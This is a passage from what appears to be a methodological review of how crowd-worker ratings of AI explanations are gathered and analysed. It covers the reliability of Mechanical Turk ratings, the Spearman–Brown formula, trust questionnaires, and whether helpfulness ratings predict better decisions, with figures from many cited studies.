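*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) tested how stable ratings are by running the same rating task three times. The workers rated stories rather than explanations, but many explanation studies also have a few workers rate short texts on a 5-point scale.

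The researchers took 200 writing prompts from Reddit, each with a story of up to 150 words that a person had written in response. Three workers rated each story's grammar, coherence, likability and relevance to the prompt, and each earned 20 cents per story. All the workers were in English-speaking countries and had an approval rate above 90% and at least 1,000 approved HITs. The researchers posted the task on weekdays between 11:00 and 11:30 a.m. Pacific time and recruited entirely new workers each day. The table gives the average rating, with alpha in brackets.

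| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 4.00 (0.21) | 3.86 (−0.03) | 3.98 (0.18) |
| Coherence | 4.11 (0.14) | 3.92 (−0.03) | 4.05 (0.13) |
| Relevance | 3.71 (0.27) | 3.71 (0.02) | 3.46 (0.26) |
| Likability | 3.37 (0.11) | 3.73 (−0.04) | 3.42 (0.07) |

Agreement was low every day, and on the second day it was no better than chance. The average ratings also changed, although the stories stayed the same. Likability rose by 0.36 points from the first day to the second, and relevance fell by 0.25 points from the second to the third.

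Each average comes from 600 ratings, but the ratings weren't independent, because a few workers rated more than half of the stories while most rated only one or two. If they had been independent, the difference between two days' averages would have a standard error of about 0.07 points, and a change of 0.25 would be very unlikely. A worker who supplies 60 of the 600 ratings and is one point stricter than average lowers the day's average by 0.1 points, so replacing a handful of workers could account for most of these shifts.

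Many workers also can't have read the stories carefully. Mechanical Turk's time records were misleading, because workers could accept several HITs at once and let the timers run while they did them one by one. Karpinska and colleagues instead measured the time between a worker's submissions. One worker who averaged 360 seconds per story in the official records really averaged 22, with a median of 13. Across the experiments, about 42% of ratings came from workers whose median time was under 40 seconds, and the share ranged from 20% to 72%.

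Removing these workers' ratings raised the second day's average coherence rating from 3.92 to 4.33 but hardly changed the average for relevance. When the researchers tightened the entry requirements to a 99% approval rate and 10,000 approved tasks, 35% of the ratings still came from people who worked that fast.

These results show that comparing types of explanation using ratings from different crowds can mislead. If one crowd gives highlights an average of 3.4 for helpfulness and another gives if-then rules 3.7, the gap might come from the crowds, since Karpinska and colleagues found a gap of that size for identical stories. Taschdjian's robot study used separate cohorts, so such a gap could not have been distinguished from a real difference between the types. Researchers can assign workers to types at random and, as Karpinska and colleagues recommend, limit how many items each worker rates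 so that a few strict or hurried people don't dominate one group.

### Rating two things side by side

Random assignment doesn't solve another problem, which appeared when Karpinska and colleagues added stories written by GPT-2, a 2019 language model. Its stories were grammatical but often made little sense. Some workers rated only GPT-2's stories, while others saw GPT-2's story and the human one for the same prompt together and rated both. Three English teachers also rated all 200 human stories and, a week later, 200 of GPT-2's.

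| | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, human stories alone (range over three days) | 3.86–4.00 | 3.92–4.11 | 3.46–3.71 | 3.37–3.73 |
| Workers, GPT-2's stories alone | 3.94 | 3.82 | 3.44 | 3.42 |
| Workers, human stories shown with GPT-2's | 3.83 | 3.83 | 3.49 | 3.48 |
| Workers, GPT-2's stories shown with human ones | 3.82 | 3.39 | 2.70 | 2.99 |
| Teachers, human stories | 4.50 | 4.38 | 3.82 | 3.69 |
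| Teachers, GPT-2's stories | 4.56 | 3.73 | 2.54 | 2.96 |

When different workers rated the human-written and GPT-2 stories, GPT-2's scored about as well as the human ones. On every quality, at least one day's average for the human stories was close to GPT-2's. When workers saw both stories together, they rated GPT-2's significantly lower on everything except grammar. Most of the gap in relevance came from a drop in GPT-2's score, from 3.44 to 2.70, while the human stories stayed near their usual level.

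Karpinska and colleagues think workers adjust their scale to what they see. Someone who reads only incoherent stories may start giving the better ones a 4. The teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a scale, and most workers never rated that many. The teachers saw the two kinds of story separately but still told them apart, perhaps because the same three people rated both and had plenty of practice.

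In a between-group study, workers who see only poor explanations may rate them as highly as other workers rate good ones, even if the researcher formed the groups at random. Accuracy is less affected, because 15 correct answers out of 20 means the same in both groups. A researcher might therefore compare accuracy between groups but have each worker rate several types of explanation. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) had participants rate three types of explanation for the same verdict. They saw the three together, under the neutral labels A, B and C, in a new random order for each claim.

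Side-by-side ratings draw attention to differences that people might never notice if they saw one explanation at a time. A clear preference in such a study shows that people can tell two explanations apart, but not that they would find one more helpful in ordinary use.

### When repeated studies match

Some ratings from Mechanical Turk were much more stable. In *QAScore*, Ji, Lyu and colleagues (2022) had workers rate questions about Wikipedia passages by saying how far they agreed with four statements, such as "The question is easy to understand." The questions came from ten computer programs and from human writers. The researchers ran the study twice with different raters, and the average scores of these 11 sources had a correlation of 0.955 between the two runs.

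Ji and colleagues took several precautions that Karpinska and colleagues had not taken in their three-day test. Each HIT contained questions from all 11 sources about the same passage, so every worker compared them directly. It also contained damaged questions, in which the researchers had replaced some words with unrelated text. They kept only workers who rated the damaged questions significantly lower than the originals, which was 35% of workers in the first run and 37% in the second. Finally, they *standardised* each worker's scores:

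*z* = (score − worker's average) / standard deviation of the worker's scores.

If each worker's ratings are standardised, a strict worker's 3 and a generous worker's 5 can both count as one standard deviation above that worker's average. Standardised scores are only relative, so they can show that workers preferred one explanation to another, but not whether workers found either helpful.

The correlation of 0.955 also overstates how stable the results were for similar programs. The sources ranged from human writers to quite poor programs, and two runs can easily rank such different sources in roughly the same order. One middling program fell from fifth place in the first run to ninth in the second. Explanation studies often compare two or three fairly similar designs, so their rankings may be as unstable as those of the middling programs.

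*ReproHum #0087-01* (Loakman and Lin, 2024) repeated part of an earlier study in which people ranked three explanations for each of 40 fact-checking items by coverage, or how much of the important information an explanation included. The new rankings differed slightly from the old ones but supported the same main conclusions.

In *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) argue that human evaluations of generated text rarely produce replicable results because they are poorly documented. Karpinska and colleagues surveyed 45 papers that used Mechanical Turk for such evaluations. Fourteen didn't give the number of raters, 32 didn't describe the workers' qualifications, and 35 didn't report the pay.

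### How many workers should rate each explanation

Averaging several workers' scores makes them more reliable, because individual quirks partly cancel out. The *Spearman–Brown formula* shows by how much.

Imagine that an explanation's score is the sum of its true average helpfulness and a random error by the worker. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between explanations. If a single worker's scores have a reliability ρ, then a share ρ of the variation is real and 1 − ρ is error. Averaging *k* workers divides the error variance by *k* and leaves the real part unchanged. The reliability of the average is therefore

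*R* = ρ / [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*k*] = *k*ρ / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ].

This formula has the same form as the earlier one for the correlation between two sessions of the guessing game, with workers in place of games. With many ratings, Krippendorff's alpha for squared differences closely estimates ρ. On the days with higher agreement in Karpinska and colleagues' study, alpha was around 0.2 for grammar, so 0.2 is a realistic value for ρ.

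| Workers per explanation | Reliability of the average if ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 0.80 |
| 25 | 0.86 |

In Karpinska and colleagues' survey, the most common choice was three workers per item. With ρ = 0.2, more than half of the variation in the average of three workers' ratings would be error.
Raising the reliability of the average to 0.8 would take 16 workers per item.

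Nadeem, He and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation*, found a similar number in practice. They had 25 Mechanical Turk workers rate how likely each sentence was to appear in a news article. The average ratings stabilized after about 15 workers per sentence.

Ratings from so many workers are expensive. Karpinska and colleagues paid $144, including fees, for three ratings of each of 200 stories. Sixteen ratings of each would have cost $896, partly because Mechanical Turk adds a surcharge to HITs with ten or more assignments.

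Extra ratings per explanation are useful for picking out the least helpful explanations, which requires a reliable score for each one. A researcher who only wants to know whether people prefer rules to highlights on average would do better to spend the same money on more explanations with fewer ratings each, because errors also cancel out across explanations. This is how Karpinska and colleagues' side-by-side test could separate GPT-2 from human writers even though none of its alphas exceeded 0.20.

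The formula assumes that each new worker is as careful as the last and makes independent errors. If the extra workers are mostly hurried, reliability grows more slowly. Adding workers also doesn't remove errors that everyone shares, such as a tendency to rate long explanations highly.

### How unreliable ratings weaken correlations

Researchers often want to know whether workers perform better with explanations that others have rated as helpful. Random errors in the ratings make this relationship look weaker than it is. They don't change how ratings and performance vary together on average, but they make the ratings more spread out, and a correlation is the shared variation divided by the spread of each measure. The result is

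observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of performance).

The table shows the correlation a study would find, on average, if the true correlation between an explanation's helpfulness and the accuracy of workers who use it were 0.5. The first result is for a perfect measure of performance, and the second is for a measure with a reliability of 0.4.

| Workers rating each explanation | Reliability of ratings | Correlation, perfect performance measure | Correlation, performance reliability of 0.4 |
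|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.28 |

With only one rating per explanation, a fairly strong relationship looks weak and is much harder to detect. A study needs about 29 explanations to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, but more than 150 for a correlation of 0.22. A researcher who finds a weak correlation may therefore mistake noisy helpfulness ratings for worthless ones.

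The measured correlation can also be too strong. The formula assumes that errors in the ratings are unrelated to errors in performance. In Ray and colleagues' guessing game, players rated the explanations themselves, so an easy round could have raised both the rating and the chance of winning. Having other workers rate the explanations would prevent this.

### Error or difference of opinion

All of these calculations treat disagreement as error, and researchers dispute whether that is right.

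Some inconsistency in ratings clearly comes from carelessness. A worker who spends 13 seconds on a story of up to 150 words hasn't read it properly. Even careful raters have lapses. When Karpinska and colleagues asked two teachers to look again at 60 stories on which the two had strongly disagreed, one of the teachers disagreed with their own earlier rating in about 20% of cases.

Workers may disagree about how helpful an explanation is because it helps some of them more than others. For example, highlights may help a worker who is unsure whether a review is fake but not one who has already spotted the fake. If the first rates the highlights 5 and the second rates them 1, both ratings may be accurate. Averaging ratings from many such workers would give a very reliable score of about 3, which describes neither group's experience. Researchers could raise agreement by telling workers exactly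 what counts as helpful, but they would then be measuring how well workers follow the instructions.

After discussing their scores, the teachers reached a consensus on 80% of the stories. Some of their disagreements had arisen because one teacher knew something the other didn't. Others came from an unclear question about grammar. One teacher gave slang a high score because it suited the story, while the other gave it a low score because it broke the rules. The remaining disagreements came from differences in how strict the teachers were.

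A researcher can partly separate error from opinion by having workers rate the same explanation twice. Workers who repeat their own scores but differ from one another probably have different opinions, while those who can't match their own scores will show low agreement with other people whatever their opinions are. Ji and colleagues' HITs included three exact repeats among the 20 questions. Because workers may remember their first score, the second rating should not come soon after the first.

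In *A Graph-Enhanced Defense Framework for Explainable Fake News Detection with LLM*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that part of the disagreement comes from how people use the scale. They had five adults rate explanations that several AI methods had produced for 30 news claims. They calculated alpha for both the original and the normalised scores. They also calculated *Kendall's W*, which measures how similarly people rank the methods and is 1 when everyone gives the same ranking.

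| | Alpha, original scores | Alpha, normalised scores | Kendall's W | Average correlation between two people's rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleadingness | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Informativeness | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Soundness | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Readability | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Normalising roughly doubled three of the four alphas, which supports the idea that some people were stricter than others. Even so, none came near 0.67. Wang and colleagues put more weight on the rankings, which they call reasonably stable.

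People agreed on the rankings less than *W* suggests, because *W* averages 0.2 when five people rank at random. The last column uses (5*W* − 1)/4, which assumes no ties, to convert *W* to a scale on which random rankings average 0. These correlations are still much higher than the alphas, but alpha measures agreement on individual scores rather than on rankings of whole methods. If the rankings came from each person's averages over 30 claims, as seems likely, much of the random error had already cancelled out.

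The methods also differed greatly. One pieced together sentences from news reports, while another received the correct verdict before writing its explanation, so most people would probably rank those two the same way. The study gives good reason to trust such broad comparisons, but little to trust one person's score for a single explanation.

In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed Mechanical Turk workers two AI-written answers to the same search query, one well supported and the other weaker. Workers said which they trusted more, then judged the pair again with explanations. One kind of explanation listed an answer's sources or warned that it had none. Workers trusted the well-supported answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 of 300 with them.

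The workers also had to justify each choice. Some trusted an answer because it cited sources, but one wrote that "Sources are not needed for subjective questions". Others relied on what they already knew or preferred the answer with more practical advice. The workers disagreed about what makes an answer trustworthy, so more careful workers would not necessarily have agreed with each other more.

Łajewska and Balog also checked whether workers had understood the answers by asking which aspects of the topic each answer covered. Workers got 425 of 600 questions (71%) right. The researchers describe this as high overall data quality, which seems generous given that all of the workers had earlier passed a test with at least four correct answers out of five. Some of the trust judgments probably came from people who had misread the answers.

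The study had only 21 workers. Ten people completed each of its five HITs, and six workers did all five, so those six supplied 30 of the 50 completed HITs (60%). A different 21 workers might have responded quite differently to the explanations. Since ten people judged every pair, the researchers could have calculated how much they agreed, but the paper doesn't report this.

### Whether trust questions measure one thing

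Studies often measure trust with several questions and average the answers. This makes sense only if the questions measure the same attitude. Researchers usually check with *Cronbach's alpha*, which, despite its name, has little to do with Krippendorff's. If *k* questions have an average correlation *r* with one another, its standardised form is

*kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*].

This is the Spearman–Brown formula again, with questions in place of workers. It estimates how reliably a set of questions measures differences between people, but not whether different people agree about an AI.

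*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) tested the most widely used trust questionnaire in AI research, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 to measure trust in automation in general. Seven of its 12 statements are positive, such as "I am confident in the AI", and five are negative. Many researchers reverse the scores for the negative statements and then average all 12.

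The study recruited its participants on Prolific, not Mechanical Turk, and 1,485 remained after the researchers removed unsuitable responses. Each person watched one video of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car, and filled in the questionnaire after each. One system worked well and the other badly. The faulty chatbot, for example, said that 50 is bigger than 5,000.

The questionnaire clearly distinguished the good chatbot from the bad one. On the 7-point scale, average trust was 4.57 for the good chatbot and 2.00 for the bad one, while average distrust was 2.31 and 4.81, respectively. Internal consistency was also high, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94 for the positive statements and 0.88 for the negative ones. This implies average correlations of roughly 0.7 and 0.6 between the statements in each set.

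The 12 statements did not fit together as a single scale. Scharowski and colleagues found that a statistical model with two underlying attitudes, trust and distrust, fitted much better than a model with one. One measure of misfit, which should be below 0.06, was 0.157 for the one-attitude model and 0.103 for the two-attitude model. Even the better model missed that standard, though it met the standards for two other measures. Trust and distrust were closely related, with a correlation of −0.70, but the questionnaire's designers had found them to be near-perfect opposites, with correlations of about −0.95.

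The researchers therefore recommend reporting trust and distrust separately, because a single average can hide differences between people. Someone who answers 6 to all 12 statements gets an overall score of 4.3 after the distrust statements are reversed, while someone who answers 4 to all of them gets 4.0. The first person may have strong reasons both to trust and to distrust the AI, or may have clicked 6 without reading. The second may have no opinion. Separate trust and distrust scores would be 6 and 6 for the first person and 4 and 4 for the second, which would at least show that they answered differently.

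Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation for the two-part result. People sometimes misread negative statements or miss the word that makes them negative. All the distrust statements are negative and all the trust statements are positive, so the wording alone could make trust and distrust look like two attitudes. The researchers still prefer two scores, partly because earlier theories treat distrust as more than a lack of trust.

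Many explanation studies can't check how consistent their trust ratings are, because they ask a single question about trust or write their own questions for one study. Even a well-tested questionnaire needs to be checked again when researchers change its wording, but Scharowski and colleagues say researchers rarely do this. High internal consistency also doesn't guarantee that ratings are stable over time. Nobody in this study rated the same video twice, so the results don't show whether people would have given the same answers a week later.

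## Whether ratings predict what workers do

If ratings predicted good decisions, a short questionnaire could replace a long and costly experiment. The claim that they do can mean several things:

- Types of explanation that get higher ratings lead to better decisions.
- Workers who give higher ratings make better decisions than other workers.
- Each worker decides better on the items where they rate the explanation highly.

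One of these can be true without the others. For example, confident workers may rate everything highly and also decide well, even if the type of explanation makes no difference. A designer choosing between two explanations mainly needs to know whether the first is true.

### Measuring reliance on a number

When a task has only a few possible answers, researchers can count how often workers accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. When the answer is a number, workers can go part of the way towards the AI, and a common measure is

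shift = (final answer − first answer) / (AI's answer − first answer).

Suppose a worker predicts that a student will get a grade of 10, the AI predicts 14, and the worker changes the prediction to 13. The shift is (13 − 10) / (14 − 10) = 0.75, meaning the worker moved three quarters of the way to the AI's prediction. A worker who ignores the AI has a shift of 0, and one who copies it has a shift of 1. The shift doesn't measure whether the change made the prediction more accurate. If the student got 11, the worker's error grew from one point to two. Small changes also produce large shifts when the first prediction is close to the AI's. For example, a worker who starts at 13 and lowers the prediction by one point has a shift of −1.

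In their grade-prediction study, Shafti and colleagues measured the size of the change in grade points, without dividing it by the distance to the AI's answer. They built 12 versions of the study by combining two AIs, three explanation conditions (good, poor or none), and practice rounds with or without explanations. The better AI had a typical error of 2.9 grade points and the worse one 4.1. The explanations showed which facts about the student had raised or lowered the predicted grade. Poor explanations came from the other AI, so they didn't match the prediction on the screen. The 167 workers, about 14 per version, each made 30 practice predictions with feedback and then 30 more in two steps.

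Workers changed their answers more when they had the better AI. Among those workers, those who saw no explanation changed their answers more than those who saw good explanations, but ended up with larger errors. Judging these two versions by the size of the shift would therefore have favored the one that led to worse predictions. According to the paper's discussion, explanations increased the shift, but the results for good explanations show the opposite.

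The raw size of the change also depends on where a worker starts. If the AI says 14 and two workers both move halfway towards it, the one who started at 4 moves five points and the one who started at 12 moves one. Shafti and colleagues found that workers with larger first errors moved more (r = 0.31) and concluded that the AI influenced them more. Such workers often started further from the AI's answer, so the ratio of the change to that starting distance would have been a fairer measure.

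The researchers propose the shift as an alternative to trust ratings, which they consider too subjective. But they omitted workers' answers about their attitudes to AI from the results, so the study can't show whether the two measures agree.

### Trusting one explanation and deciding better with another

Buçinca and colleagues directly compared ratings with decisions in two Mechanical Turk experiments that used the same 24 food photographs. In the proxy task, workers saw the true fat content of each plate and predicted what the AI would decide. In the real decision task, they judged the fat content themselves while seeing the AI's recommendation. Workers given explanations saw examples in one half of the session and rules (a list of ingredients) in the other. The AI was wrong about six of the plates.

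| | Proxy task: examples | Proxy task: rules | Real decision: examples | Real decision: rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Workers who trusted this AI more | 58% | 42% | 35% | 65% |
| Workers who preferred this AI | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

The 183 workers in the proxy task trusted example-based explanations more, while the workers making real decisions trusted rule-based ones more. A researcher who ran only the proxy task would have recommended the explanation that people liked less in actual use. Performance on the proxy task would not have helped the researcher choose, because workers predicted the AI's decisions correctly 64% of the time with both kinds of explanation.

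Ratings from the real decision were also misleading about which explanations helped workers catch the AI's mistakes. Workers trusted the rules more, and 68% found them more helpful than the examples, but they caught 63% of mistakes with examples and 48% with rules (p = 0.01). When the AI was right, they did about equally well with examples (78%) and rules (81%).

The researchers suggest that effort explains both results. Workers in the proxy task had to study the explanations, found the rules more demanding, and preferred the easier examples. Workers making real decisions could skip the explanations. They may have accepted the AI's answer to avoid working through the ingredients, and a demanding explanation may also have made the AI look more competent. A small in-person study fits this account. Eleven people made the real decisions while thinking aloud, which forced them to pay attention,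 and eight preferred the examples, as most workers in the proxy task had. However, they were mainly graduate students, so they differed from the crowd workers in other ways besides how closely they read.

The comparison between examples and rules is fairly reliable, because the same 65 workers saw both and Buçinca and colleagues got the same main results when they repeated both experiments. But the AI made only three mistakes in each half of the session, so the gap between 63% and 48% is less than half a photograph per worker.

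The evidence that explanations helped at all is weaker. The real decision involved 102 workers, of whom 18 had no AI, 19 saw recommendations alone and 65 saw recommendations with explanations. Accuracy was 46% without AI, 68% with recommendations alone and 74% with explanations. The difference between 68% and 74% had a p-value of 0.02, but the test treated all 2,016 answers from 84 workers as independent. If the correlation between one worker's answers was as low as 0.05, the p-value would be about 0.12.

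### High ratings and wins in the guessing game

Ray and colleagues found a positive link between ratings and performance in an image-guessing game. When players rated the explanations "Helping a lot", they won significantly more often than in their first session, which had no explanations. When they gave lower ratings, they won about as often as in that session or slightly less. The link was strongest for related questions and weak for highlights.

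As discussed earlier, neither the outcome of the game nor easy photographs explain this link. But the link doesn't show that the explanations caused the wins, because the quality of the AI's answers could have affected both. Independent workers judged how correct the answers and explanations were, and more correct answers tended to come with more correct explanations (the correlation was 0.37 for related questions and 0.33 for highlights). When the AI interpreted a photograph correctly, it was more likely to give both a useful answer and a sensible explanation, and the player could win with the answer alone.

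Ratings can predict wins even when explanations have no effect. Suppose the AI's answers are mostly right in 50 games, of which players win 80%, and mostly wrong in another 50, of which they win 40%. If players call the explanations helpful in 70% of the first 50 games and 30% of the others, they win 34 of the 50 games with high ratings (68%) and 26 of the 50 with low ratings (52%).

Another reason for doubt is that explanations independent judges considered correct did not by themselves raise the win rate, though those they considered incorrect lowered it. Players' own ratings were more clearly associated with wins, perhaps because they also reflected how sure the players felt.

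Ray and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of explanations by looking at games in which the AI's answers were mostly wrong. Players won significantly more of these games when at least one explanation was correct than when they had no explanations (p = 0.013). This comparison accounts for the answers' overall accuracy. But a game with a correct explanation probably also contained at least one good answer, and longer games had more chances to include one.

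An experiment could settle the question by having one group of workers rate explanations of a fixed set of answers and another group play the game. The players would see the same answers with a highly rated explanation, a poorly rated one or none, chosen at random. If those with highly rated explanations won more often, the difference could not be due to better answers or more confident players.

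### People who trusted the AI less and did better

*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) found the opposite link in a study of 136 people on Prolific. Participants read short passages and judged whether an AI had answered questions about them correctly. Each person judged four right answers and four wrong ones and, depending on their group, saw highlights made by a program or a person, a written explanation, or no explanation. People who judged more answers correctly trusted the AI less (r = −0.38) and rated the explanations as less helpful (r = −0.26) and less satisfying (r = −0.25).

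The choice of answers largely explains these correlations. People accepted 95% of the right answers but rejected only 52% of the wrong ones, so nearly all the differences in their scores came from the wrong answers, and the scores mostly measured scepticism. If the AI had been right 90% of the time, someone who believed everything would have scored 90%, and the correlation with trust could easily have been positive. Pafla and colleagues acknowledge that their AI's low accuracy may have produced the link.

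Spotting errors may also have caused the distrust, rather than the reverse. Participants rated their trust after judging all eight answers, so those who had spotted several errors had good reason to trust the AI less. If so, the ratings reflected what people had learned about the AI, even though high trust went with poor performance.

The averages for the different explanations are less conclusive. Participants rated highlights made by people 1.2 points more helpful on a 5-point scale than highlights made by a program using a method called integrated gradients. Yet they judged 81% of answers correctly with the program's highlights, 72% with the human ones and 79% with none. The differences in accuracy were not significant, and most groups had only about 15 people.

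### Useful explanations against placebos

A good rating scale should distinguish useful explanations from placebos, which contain no useful information. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested this on Mechanical Turk in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*. Workers practised chess puzzles with an AI that recommended a move when they made a mistake. One group saw only the move. Another also saw a placebo such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third saw the move with a useful explanation such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". (A fork attacks two pieces at once.) All three groups then solved up to five test puzzles without help.

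The score for a puzzle was 1 / √(moves × seconds), so a worker who solved one in two moves and 30 seconds got 0.129. The group with useful explanations also averaged 0.129 on the test. The placebo group's average was significantly lower (p = 0.024) at 0.102, equivalent to two moves in 48 seconds. The group without explanations averaged 0.110, not significantly different from either.

The groups did not differ significantly in how they rated the practice, the AI or how much its explanations had taught them. Shymanski and colleagues conclude that workers were equally satisfied with useful and useless explanations. But only about 30 workers per group answered the survey, enough to reliably detect a difference of 0.7 standard deviations or more. The survey could have missed a moderate preference for the useful explanations.

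The test scores are also limited because they describe only the more successful attempts. The researchers discarded 163 of the 371 attempts because workers had not finished, had taken more than five minutes or had made more than ten mistakes. Reassuringly, they removed about the same share from each group.

A second experiment was larger and better suited to the question. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), Shymanski, Brue and Sen recruited 189 people on Prolific and taught them to choose the best age for claiming American Social Security pensions. Some participants saw useful explanations, such as that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments. Others saw placebos, which only restated that the recommended age paid the most, or no explanations. In the test, participants who had seen useful explanations were wrong by an average of 2.52 years, compared with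 3.05 after placebos (p = 0.0025) and 2.87 after no explanations (p = 0.07).

This time the researchers tested directly whether the ratings were similar. Satisfaction with the AI differed by less than half a point on a 7-point scale between the useful and placebo groups (p = 0.048), so a satisfaction survey would have missed a real difference in what people had learned. When participants rated how much the explanations had helped them understand, useful explanations scored 0.3 standard deviations higher. That difference was not significant (p = 0.09), but the study had only 63 people per group, and reliably detecting an effect of that size takes about 175 per group. Asking about understanding may therefore distinguish useful explanations from placebo ones even when asking about satisfaction doesn't.

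Some ratings did follow individual performance. People with larger test errors tended to be less satisfied with the practice (r = −0.39) and to think the explanations had taught them less (r = −0.32). Satisfaction with the AI had almost no correlation with errors (r = −0.07). But participants saw their error and bonus after every test question and gave their ratings at the end. Someone who had just done badly would probably disagree with one of the statements they rated, "The practice section prepared me well for the test section," whatever the practice was like.

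### Errors that workers notice

Ratings seem to reflect flaws that people can see. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 Mechanical Turk workers each read one AI judgment about whether the behaviour in an illustrated scenario was morally acceptable, along with the AI's step-by-step reasoning. The researchers had left some of the reasoning intact and damaged the rest in one of three ways. Workers said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

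| Reasoning | Workers who reported an error | Agreement (1 to 7) | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| An important step missing | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| A contradiction added | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| An invented detail added | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Trust fell by about a point when the reasoning contained a contradiction or an invented detail, but by only 0.37 points when a step was missing. Among workers who read damaged reasoning, those who reported an error rated their trust at 1.99 on average, while those who missed it rated theirs at 3.12, almost the same as workers who read intact reasoning.

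Park and colleagues emphasise that people trust flawed reasoning when they agree with its conclusion. Trust correlated with agreement at 0.82 and with reporting an error at −0.45. The negative correlation is partly good news, since people who find an error should trust the AI less. The ratings are unreliable when people overlook the error, and the errors they overlooked most often were missing steps.

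The researchers also varied the AI's tone. Across both intact and damaged reasoning, workers reported errors in 40.5% of cases when the AI sounded confident and 50.4% when it sounded hesitant. Trust ratings hardly changed (2.70 for confident, 2.56 for hesitant), so a trust questionnaire alone would not have shown that a confident tone made people less critical.

Workers answered the question about errors first, which may have made them look harder than usual and affected their later ratings. The researchers treat agreement as a behavioural measure, but workers only stated an opinion about the verdict and made no decision of their own that could turn out right or wrong.

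### Explanations that persuade

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked people to judge whether an AI's answers were right. They recruited high-school graduates on Prolific, 25 for each of five conditions, and showed them eight science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Few participants could solve the problems themselves. The AI's answers were right half the time, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

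| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | Explanation called helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | 54% | |
| The AI's full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 60% | 57% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% | 56% | 64% |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 58% | 83% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% | 72% |

Participants found the one-sided argument helpful most often, but they also accepted the most wrong answers when they saw it. They accepted the fewest when they saw arguments on both sides. Each row is based on about 200 judgments, so the standard error of a difference in accuracy is about five percentage points, and the ranking of the conditions could easily change if the study were repeated.

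Palod and colleagues define *false trust* as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Their figures show that one-sided arguments and full reasoning both decreased false trust compared with the answer alone, although they write that both increased it. False trust is 58 / (58 + 74), or 44%, for the one-sided argument and 54 / (54 + 60), or 47%, for the answer alone. The one-sided argument made people accept slightly more wrong answers and many more right ones, so wrong answers were a smaller share of the answers they accepted.

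The clearest pattern appears when the judgments are divided by whether the participant found the explanation helpful.

| Explanation | AI's answer accepted: helpful | AI's answer accepted: not helpful | Accuracy: helpful | Accuracy: not helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 87% | 36% | 56% | 67% |
| Summary | 77% | 25% | 57% | 58% |
| Argument for | 69% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Arguments for and against | 60% | 51% | 64% | 51% |

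With every kind of explanation, people accepted more of the AI's answers when they rated the explanation as helpful, but their ratings were not consistently related to their accuracy. The ratings were therefore a much better guide to whether people would rely on the AI than to whether that reliance was justified. Similarly, Alipour and colleagues found that higher ratings were associated with better predictions only when the AI was right.

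Participants judged the answer before rating the explanation, so they may have called an explanation helpful because they had already accepted its conclusion. The rating measured whether they thought the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, which is different from helping them decide whether the answer was right.

### What meta-analyses add

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments, which helps when single studies are too small. Pafla and colleagues cite one for which Schemmer and colleagues found only nine suitable studies among hundreds. It showed no significant improvement in performance when people saw explanations as well as the AI's advice. Pafla and colleagues note that the effect can be as small as 0.07 standard deviations. By the formula given earlier, an experiment would need 3,200 workers per group to detect an effect that small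 reliably.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a much larger analysis of newer systems, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The same researchers' 2024 meta-analysis, mostly of older kinds of AI, found similar differences of 0.64 and 0.23.

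Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI in experiments where the AI gave explanations (p = 0.002). This doesn't necessarily contradict Schemmer and colleagues, who compared advice with explanations to advice without them. Vaccaro and colleagues measured the gain over people working alone, which includes the benefit of the advice itself, and compared it across experiments that may also have differed in tasks, participants and AI systems. They call this part of the analysis exploratory and say it doesn't establish causes. They also found that crowd workers tended to benefit less from AI than other participants, so experiments on Mechanical Turk may understate how much AI helps people elsewhere.

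Neither result shows whether ratings predict performance. Vaccaro and colleagues left out papers that measured only people's subjective experience, and they combined only differences in performance.

### The case for ratings

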